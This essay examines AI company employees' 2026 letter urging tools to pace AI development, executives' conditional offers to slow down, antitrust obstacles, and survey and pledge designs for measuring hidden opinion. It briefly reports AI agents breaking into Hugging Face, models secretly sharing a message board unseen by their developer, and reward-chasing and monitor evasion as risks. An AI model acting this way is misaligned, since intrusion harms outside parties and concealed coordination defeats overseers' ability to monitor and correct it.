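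In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in a "clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the letter.

Other signatories described changes that had developed over a longer period. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written his own code a year earlier, but now gave Claude general instructions and let it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote that AI had "drastically altered how we work". Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

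These people were reporting new opinions or new reasons for concern. People may suddenly agree in public because they have just changed their minds or because they have just stopped hiding what they thought. The comments favour the first explanation, although people who volunteer a comment may not be typical. The view that the race was dangerous was not new, but the people quoted from the 2025 discussion had hardly hidden it.

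The companies' support for the letter also made signing less risky. In 2025 Nanda had worried about annoying senior managers, but in July 2026 an Anthropic employee could sign the same letter as the chief executive. The estimated share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, lower at OpenAI and lowest at Google. OpenAI endorsed the letter, although Altman did not sign it, while Google had not endorsed it. We would expect this order if managers' approval made staff more likely to sign, but it could also mean that Anthropic attracts people who are more worried about AI.

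Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the US military's demands for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The launch-day list for "Pacing the Frontier" had 521 signatures from the same two companies, a little over half as many. The organisers may have reached different people or had less time. But the earlier letter also put pressure on managers, so the comparison makes it harder to argue that fear of managers was all that stopped most Google and OpenAI staff from signing in July.

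Most staff did not sign the letter. Trask's figures for the three companies imply that about 96 percent had not signed by the first evening. Some of them must have disagreed with its position, while others may have agreed but not heard about the letter, not wanted the attention, or not thought signing was worth the trouble.

Estimates of support for the letter depend on what share of supporters signed it. If half of them signed, about 8 percent of staff at the three companies supported the letter. If only one in ten signed, about 42 percent did. Differences in signing rates between the companies are just as hard to interpret. If 20 percent of supporters signed at Anthropic and only 4 percent at Google, roughly half the staff at each company supported the letter.

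If many employees had stayed silent because they thought they were alone, seeing more than 1,100 names should have led them to sign, as in Kuran's example of the ten researchers. But only 190 more people had signed by August 2, an increase of about 17 percent. This is evidence against there being many such employees. It isn't decisive, because some may have heard how much support the letter had while it was still circulating, and others may have thought, like the students in Hong Kong, that a large crowd didn't need one more person.

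A recent change in employees' opinions therefore explains the letter better than hidden agreement does, though its mild wording and the companies' approval also help explain it. Some pluralistic ignorance could still have existed in the weeks before the letter appeared, if employees' beliefs about their colleagues' views lagged behind a rapid change of opinion, as in Gavrilets and colleagues' model. But nobody asked employees before July 28 how many of their colleagues would support such a request, so the size of any error is unknown.

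Outsiders were clearly surprised. Mowshowitz thought the letter showed that support was stronger than people had believed, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who publishes forecasts about AI, became substantially more optimistic that the world would choose wisely. Their reactions suggest that observers had underestimated support among the companies' employees, but don't show that the employees themselves had done so.

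### What employees learned about each other

Some people signed to change what their colleagues knew. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination "becomes possible" once people in China, the United States and the various companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

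The letter created some common knowledge. Anyone at OpenAI could see the names from Anthropic, and could assume that people at Anthropic had seen OpenAI's. But this common knowledge covered only what the signatories had agreed to, that governments should prepare tools for pacing AI development. Klingner took the letter to show a shared wish to slow down, but several of the comments published beside his contradict that.

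Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI could "do more harm than good" without proper care. He signed because he preferred a carefully prepared plan to one invented during a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

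Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the letter but commented that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. A rival who saw only his signature would learn that he wanted tools for pacing AI development. His comment also shows that he would not want OpenAI to slow down first, which is more useful to a rival trying to predict OpenAI's conduct.

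Signatories also disagreed about what China would do. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American companies was feasible and perhaps even straightforward, but feared that an arms race with China would lead people to take terrible risks. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had signaled that it wanted to work together on safety. The letter had no signatories from China, so the list of names could not settle which expectation was right.

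In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that top staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Someone who read only that would overestimate how many signatories wanted an immediate slowdown. In 2025, employees may have underestimated their colleagues' caution, but after July 28 such coverage could easily have led them to overestimate it.

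The letter should have changed little for the Anthropic employee who would probably have quit if enough people elsewhere felt the same way. Even at Anthropic, fewer than one in ten employees had signed, and many signers wanted much less than a decades-long moratorium.

The signatories mostly blamed competition, not misjudged opinion. Jon Wolverton of Google thought competition kept all the companies to minimal work on catastrophic risks, even though most of the industry's leaders were worried. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, added that antitrust law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. If they are right, companies that fully understood each other's wishes would still need someone to make an agreement legal and check that everyone kept it. Experts gave Nolan a similar reason for involving the government, which could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

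### Was the wording too mild?

Soares was glad the letter existed but thought it was "softpedaling". In a clause-by-clause response, he noted that it opened by saying a dramatically better future was "not guaranteed", while experts disagreed over whether AI had a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once.

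He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", suspecting that readers would think of models escaping from test environments, while many signatories had in mind machines that might replace humanity. He doubted that more security measures or oversight would help much once AI was improving itself. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He did praise their warning that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

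Mowshowitz liked Soares' sentence better than the original, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. In his view, the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing support. Because the letter asked only for preparation, people who thought the danger was uncertain or still some way off could sign it. He considered the vagueness about risks deliberate and correct. Using "pace" also let the organisers avoid older words such as "pause" and "shutdown", which already had opponents.

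This is a good defence of the letter as a petition to Washington, where the number and seniority of the signatories mattered most, but a weaker one if the letter was meant to show employees what their colleagues thought. Suppose a quarter of the letter's supporters wanted a slowdown soon, the rest wanted only the option to slow down later, and both groups were equally likely to sign. The list of signatories would look the same if three quarters had wanted a slowdown soon. A blunter letter would have collected fewer signatures, but colleagues and rivals would have learned more from each one.

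Soares argued in 2025 that as few as 12 respected people at one company could make it easier for others to speak. If he was right, a short list of people asking for a stop might have done more than a long list asking for tools. Nobody has tested this, and a short list could also have convinced everyone else that few people supported stopping.

Other critics doubted the signatories' sincerity. The Next Web quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, on the company leaders who had signed: "They could just stop." The objection is fair to Amodei, who runs a company, but much less so to an engineer who can only resign. It also holds only if stopping alone would help, which the signatories implicitly denied by citing the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Some critics suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web noted that this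 motive was unproven, and the letter's wording fits a shared wish to limit competitors as well as it fits a shared fear of catastrophe.

OpenAI's position was hard to interpret because it had also signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download. Microsoft led the July 24 letter, which 235 companies signed, according to Willison. A company can consistently support both open weights and pacing, but any future system for pacing has more developers to monitor once people can download a powerful model and develop it further on their own computers. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter.

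### What changed afterwards

No one seems to have measured whether the letter changed what any company did. OpenAI's partial halt, the most obvious candidate, began immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, before the letter appeared. Saachi Jain, who later explained why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, signed the letter, but the model's poor test results are enough to explain that decision, and it was her job to act on them.

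The break-in also makes it hard to tell how much the letter changed opinion. In August the public learned that OpenAI's models had for months shared what amounted to a message board, which the company discovered only after the attack. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how many people became far more alarmed as these details came out. Anyone who became more willing to slow down that month could have been reacting to either the letter or the news.

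Two readers of Mowshowitz's earlier post disagreed about what the letter could achieve. One argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and doubted that this one would persuade a government unwilling to share control of AI with international bodies. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters were very useful because officials know they lack expertise and can point to a credible public signal to justify acting.

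## Executives' offers to slow down if others do

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could offer little beyond their names, but during 2026 several of the people who run the companies offered to slow down, usually on the condition that their rivals did the same.

### From Davos to the White House

Hassabis and Amodei spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis thought AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities was five to ten years away, while Amodei thought it might take only one or two. According to the transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace than even he predicted might be good, "but that would require some coordination". Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace,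 and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

Amodei's condition was therefore about American chip exports, and Hassabis could do nothing to meet it. Amodei also expressed unusual trust in one rival, but he did not mention Meta or xAI.

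Anthropic made a more formal offer on June 4 in *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay about AI systems that design their own successors. The company wrote that it would "expect" to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, be able to check on one another, and agree on what started the pause, what ended it and who decided. None of this existed in June, and "expect" is a prediction about Anthropic's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

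In a post that Willison shared on June 10, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the company with the top-ranked model stop using it for frontier AI research but let everyone else have access to it. Anthropic could do this without waiting for anyone else. Howard did not want a slowdown himself, and was pointing out what a leading company could do if it wanted one.

Altman was less specific in July, when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios. He named no condition or action. Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind*, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" once one took the stakes seriously, but the passages Axios quoted also included no condition or action.

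In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, Amodei (2026) distinguished what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others. It would independently give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Limiting the rate of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The last step was for democratic governments to attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

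Altman agreed with him within days. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman accepted the downsides of going slower than OpenAI could, and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any major round of reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. This part of his statement did not depend on what rivals did, but OpenAI would judge its own safety cases.

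The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support for Amodei's proposal, and that Altman committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. Musk and Hassabis's praise for Amodei's essay does not commit xAI or Google DeepMind to anything. Meta came closest to an offer on September 29, when Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which he called "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories agreed to meet and set safety standards, but not to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

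### Agreeing on a limit

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a logarithm of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but did not know what they would be.

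He wanted developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a way to monitor models that doesn't rely on reading their written reasoning. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on every other frontier developer to say the same. OpenAI's commitment not to surrender control did not depend on what rivals did, although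 OpenAI would decide for itself whether it was keeping it.

In 2026, OpenAI's leaders publicly complained that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and said that its September halt had come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Ten years earlier, Sutskever had privately feared an unscrupulous rival.

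IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* describes a reply to OpenAI's proposed "AI speed limit" that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published on December 4. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that limiting perplexity alone would restrain the wrong models. He compared OpenAI's figures with the models' scores on a broad capability index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
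|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning had made o1 and o3 much better at solving problems without making the underlying model much better at predicting text. Kaplan warned that developers could game the measure, and that limiting the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text, might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He preferred to combine checks including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside audits, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

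A company that wanted to avoid any limit could dispute the measure indefinitely. But Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that it is hard to compare. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures less than two weeks after OpenAI published its own.

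### What a conditional offer costs

If an executive offers to slow down on the condition that every rival does too, the company bears the cost only if they all agree, so the expected cost of the offer is the cost of slowing down multiplied by the probability that they all agree. Suppose slowing down would cost a company $10 billion and it has five rivals. If its chief executive thinks each rival would independently agree with probability 0.8, the probability that all five would agree is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the expected cost is about $3.3 billion. If the chief executive instead thinks each would agree with probability 0.5, the probability that all five would agree is about 0.03 and the expected cost is about $300 million.

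An offer to slow down if every rival does can cost almost nothing when one rival is very unlikely to agree. If the chief executive gives four rivals an 80 percent chance of agreeing and a Chinese developer 5 percent, the expected cost is about $200 million. The less an executive trusts rivals to agree, the cheaper the offer is, so an outsider would need to know what the executive privately expected of them to judge how much sincerity the offer showed.

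These figures assume that the rivals decide separately. If the other four would follow the largest, and the largest had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the expected cost would be $8 billion. A chief executive who believed that and still made the offer would be risking much more than if the rivals decided separately.

The $10 billion might also be too high, because a company that slows down along with its rivals doesn't lose customers to them. A joint slowdown could even be profitable for the company in front. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* went further, arguing that the plan would protect large companies from newer ones that could not afford the regulatory burden. Neither point shows that Amodei is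 insincere, since a leader who fears a catastrophe would make the same proposal as one who wants a commercial advantage.

The offer is also close to cheap talk in the two-developer example. If its rival accepted, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would gain 2, while the insincere developer would lose 1. But if the insincere developer puts the chance of acceptance at 2 percent, its expected loss is only 0.02, which a little goodwill from regulators or job applicants would outweigh.

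In November, Amodei also narrowed Anthropic's June offer, writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he was convinced it had to slow down. He may have meant only a pause that left out China, since one of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he also cited AI's benefits and his belief that it could be built safely, and those would also be reasons against a worldwide pause.

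### How to make an offer bind

A company can make its offer more credible by giving something up before others do. OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which showed competitors how fast it was progressing, whether or not they replied. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for making this real sacrifice. Anthropic also promised unconditionally to admit evaluators, and had begun working with them by November.

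Evaluators matter because a company that offers to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have. Amodei argued that people working inside a company could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it followed the practices it claimed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluators. The American Conservative objected that Anthropic had agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to do this work. It added that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, got some of its funding from a charity whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Rivals would find it easier to trust an evaluator they had helped choose or one paid by a government.

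A promise to slow down would also be easier to check if it named a trigger. If OpenAI had promised to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, outsiders could eventually have said whether it kept its promise, if someone could check the number. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

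None of these executives offered a deposit, but the two-developer example shows how one could work. In version B, a developer gets 5 if it races alone and 4 if both hold. If each developer handed over a deposit that it would lose by racing, any deposit above 1 would make holding the better response to a rival that holds. A deposit above 2 would make holding better even against a rival that races, since the developer would otherwise get 2 by racing and 0 by holding. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, these deposits would have to be twice as large, so better verification allows a smaller deposit. A developer that secretly meant to race would also have a reason to refuse to pay a deposit.

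A law would do the most to slow development, because it can bind companies that would never volunteer. According to Diario TI, Amodei's November outline would let public agencies or licensed outsiders test models and block their training or release. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. This delay is a milder version of what Howard suggested in June. Altman and Brockman's proposal relied on agreement among the companies and gave governments no specific role.

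### Competition law

Several of these offers require a kind of agreement that could violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output as illegal "per se", without considering its justification. Felstead, an antitrust specialist at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause would be an agreement of this kind, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

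The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. The developers resume once they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still delays another's product. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had restricted competition.

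Companies could reply that they were preventing a catastrophe, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Court called this "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, since most of the potential victims have no part in the transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials don't.

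Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. He was right about the work he was describing, because a company can write safety cases or hire an auditor without its rivals' agreement. The common limits he proposed in November are different because developers would commit to each other not to build models beyond a certain point.

The government could help without a new law. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaborations between competitors, and Felstead wants the agencies to explain when courts should weigh the merits of a safety pause. In a submission, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that the main question was whether a collaboration would hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause might well fail that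 test. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

### Whether China would stop

Bessent predicted in September that China would not pause, and added that if it pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". This view of how bad losing would be corresponds to the highest level of enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Someone who holds it will take large risks to stay ahead, even if China is fairly likely to cooperate.

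The same month brought some contrary evidence. During a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. The hotline shows that both governments see some shared danger, but it doesn't require either to slow down, so Bessent could accept it and still make the same prediction.

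Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American proposals. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and keep China out of the global governance of AI. Amodei had given it grounds for suspicion by combining talks with continued restrictions on chips, which Beijing could see as an invitation to slow down while remaining behind. If China refused, Americans would learn that it disliked those terms, but not whether it would accept a slowdown that treated both countries alike. Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and did not offer a slowdown on equal terms.

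American companies could slow down for a while without losing their lead, even if China never slowed down. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep working at full speed. If the Americans worked at half speed, their lead would shrink by half a month every month and last a year. If Chinese progress fell to three quarters of full speed because Chinese developers depended on copying American models, the lead would last two years. Bessent's prediction is therefore a much stronger argument against a long slowdown than against a short one. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

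### Lobbying against audits

Executives say they would be more careful if their rivals were too, and the state audit bills that Bores accused OpenAI of opposing come close to meeting that condition. A state could apply the same rule to every company that does business there, so a careful developer would not lose customers to a careless one. A company that feared only being undercut should want such a law.

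OpenAI could have other reasons to object, such as a badly drafted bill or the risk of different rules in every state. In its reply to Bores, OpenAI had pointed to the incident-reporting policy it was working on. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios that OpenAI did not have such a policy yet, called that "the big issue", and said other companies were in the same position. His answer didn't explain why OpenAI had opposed mandatory audits.

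Within a week of that report, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and would welcome a federal framework with consistent requirements. On September 29, Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI, agreeing to outside audits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company that supports voluntary audits and opposes mandatory ones may be keeping the right to choose a lenient auditor, or may prefer one national rule to many.

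A company also risks little by supporting a federal law while the president opposes one. If OpenAI thought Congress had a 5 percent chance of passing mandatory audits, the expected burden of endorsing them would be one twentieth of the burden of the audits themselves. Opposing a state bill that might pass is stronger evidence of what the company wants, though less so if it also offers amendments that would keep the audits mandatory. Amodei's support for his proposed law is weaker evidence for the same reason, but Anthropic let evaluators in without waiting for Congress.

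## How the gap could be measured

Executives' offers, resignation statements and court exhibits are all selective evidence. No published survey seems to have compared what an AI company's employees think with what they believe their colleagues think, as the Riyadh survey did for husbands. A secret pledge among employees, or an inspector with access to internal records, might reveal things a survey would miss.

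### A staff survey

The simplest survey would copy the Saudi one but replace the question about women's work with one about whether AI development should slow down. That would reveal any pluralistic ignorance among a company's staff, but the survey should also ask them to predict what rivals will do.

It should then ask how much the forecast matters. Employees could give the lowest probability of rivals delaying their next models at which they would want their own company to delay too. That probability was two-thirds in version A of the two-developer example, while in version B even certainty that the rival would delay was not enough.

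Suppose the typical manager at one company would want to delay if the chance that rivals would delay too was at least 70 percent, but puts that chance at 40 percent. If the true chance is 80 percent, a mistaken belief is keeping the company from delaying. If it is 50 percent, the managers are still mistaken, but learning the true chance would not make them want to delay.

Managers who would race even if their rivals were certain to hold back might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they might never have wanted to hold back. Asking them whether they would support an enforceable rule for every developer would help distinguish the two cases. In the earlier example, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from such a rule, while the insincere developer would lose.

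Rewards for accuracy discourage people from giving the answer that flatters their own company. Guesses about colleagues' answers are easy to reward because the survey records those answers. To reward forecasts of a rival's conduct, the organisers need an event that anyone can check later, such as OpenAI publishing a safety report by the day it releases its next flagship model. If an employee gives the event a probability r, the organisers could pay 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if it happens and 100 × (1 − r²) if it doesn't.

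Under this rule, people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. An employee who thinks the chance is 30 percent expects to earn $79 by saying so. Exaggerating the rival's carelessness by answering 10 percent would cut that to $75, and answering 80 percent would cut it to $54.

The most important forecast, whether OpenAI would hold back if Anthropic did, is hard to reward in this way because it can be checked only if Anthropic holds back. A partial solution is to survey both companies in the same week and ask staff at each to guess how the other's staff answered. The organisers could score these guesses immediately, but the scores would show how well staff understand what their rivals want, not how well they predict what their rivals will do.

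Anthropic's internal polls illustrate some of the problems with surveying staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. In October, Anthropic's staff took part in informal Slack polls about how much AI helped them, voting with emoji reactions that colleagues can normally see. A survey about slowing down would need to be as private as the Riyadh hotel room, and preferably run by an outside organisation.

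### Finding opinions that people hide

Some employees might not trust any promise of privacy. The Saudi study used a list experiment to check for this, and the same method would work at a large AI company.

One group of employees would see four statements, for example that the company should publish more research, that staff should be free to work from home, that the United States should sell more chips abroad, and that AI will do most of their job by 2030. They would report only how many they agreed with. A second group would see the same four statements plus a fifth, that the company should slow down even if its rivals do not. If the first group agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.6 would imply that 60 percent agreed with the fifth statement.

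With 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the answers, the standard error of that difference is

√(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.071

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 14 percentage points, so support would probably lie between 46 and 74 percent. If 40 percent of another 400 employees agreed when asked directly, the 20-point difference would suggest that some people were concealing their support. The margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so concealment could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points.

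The result could also go the other way. At a company whose leaders sign letters about pacing, employees may feel they ought to sound worried. If 60 percent agreed when asked directly but the list experiment implied that only 40 percent did, some employees would be expressing more concern than they have.

Colleagues' guesses can be compared with these two figures. If the true share is 60 percent, but only 40 percent say so when asked directly and the average guess is also 40 percent, employees have correctly predicted what their colleagues will say but mistaken it for what their colleagues think. Preference falsification would then be causing the pluralistic ignorance. In that case, a more private survey would help, but a stronger campaign for openness might not.

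Anyone who agrees with all five statements in a list experiment reveals it by answering "five", so the organisers need statements that few people would accept together. The fifth statement must not change how people answer the others. Because a list experiment hides each person's view, it cannot show whether the people who want to race are the ones who think everybody else does, the pattern psychologists use to recognise false consensus.

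The method also needs a lot of people. Halving the margin to 7 points would take 1,600 people in each group, and the two groups together would make up more than half of the Anthropic staff whom Trask found on LinkedIn in July. Splitting a team of 100 safety researchers into two groups would give a margin of 39 points, which is too wide to be useful. The method can't be used on the executives who decide when to release a model, because there are far too few of them.

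### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic has already carried out a survey of about the right size. In August 2026 it polled 1,334 of its employees, and Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while American workers expected 28 percent.

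*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary, lists the five areas the questions covered: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. These are all first-order beliefs. None of them concerns whether AI development should slow down, what colleagues think about that, or what rival developers will do.

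Anthropic missed an opportunity to find out how accurately its staff understood each other's views just after more than 500 of them had signed the employee letter. The poll began only twelve days after the letter. Its respondents could have been divided into three groups of about 445, which would have been enough for a list experiment and a direct question.

Anthropic's staff made one forecast about a company's conduct. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 95 percent expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year. If the poll had also asked about OpenAI's headcount, anyone could have checked the answers a year later. Headcount doesn't measure safety, but staff who misjudged OpenAI's hiring might misjudge other things about the company.

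Still, the survey by Sacher and colleagues shows why it is useful to ask about AI's capabilities and their consequences separately. Employees and the public expected very different things of AI, but in both groups the people who expected it to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Similarly, two rival companies might need the same level of trust before slowing down and differ only in how much they trust each other. A survey with only the question "should we slow down?" would make them look like opponents.

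The employee poll offered no "don't know" option, although people could skip questions. In the public poll, which did offer it, 12 to 21 percent of people chose it, depending on the question. It would be worth offering in a poll about rivals' intentions, because a researcher with no idea what xAI will do may otherwise answer 50 percent, and the organisers would mistake ignorance for moderate trust.

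### A sealed pledge to stop work

Survey answers don't commit respondents to anything. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a pledge that would test whether employees were prepared to act. Each signatory would promise to stop working on improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer made the same promise. The proposal doesn't specify either number. Signatories could take unpaid leave or do only safety research at work.

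The idea came partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. They had pioneered the research but could not rule out a catastrophe.

A website would check signatories' names and employers and keep the names secret unless every developer reached N signatures. It would also publish a running count for each developer under a code letter, such as 27 for one and 98 for another. Because the names would be released together, nobody would have to go first. In the earlier example of ten researchers, the chain stopped at the second, who was waiting for two colleagues to speak. With a sealed pledge, that researcher could sign immediately and still act only if the others did.

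The counts would measure people's readiness to give something up, which belief surveys leave out. The proposal cites a 2023 AI Impacts survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons, yet most such researchers continue their work. A signature would show this readiness, provided that the trigger was a real possibility.

The pledge would take effect only if N people signed, so the expected cost of signing depends on how likely a signer thinks that is. A researcher earning $400,000 a year would lose $100,000 by taking three months' unpaid leave. The expected cost is $2,000 if the researcher sees a 2 percent chance of the pledge taking effect, and $50,000 at 50 percent. Early signers therefore risk little, like the executives who make conditional offers, and later signatures are more informative. The proposal would let people withdraw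 if their circumstances changed. If the count climbed almost to N and people then began to withdraw, many of them had probably relied on the pledge never taking effect.

Finding out whether employees misjudge their rivals would also require asking them beforehand how many people at other companies they expect to sign. The code letters make it harder to compare those guesses with the actual counts, because an Anthropic researcher would not know which count was OpenAI's. The researcher could still see the lowest count, which determines whether anybody walks out.

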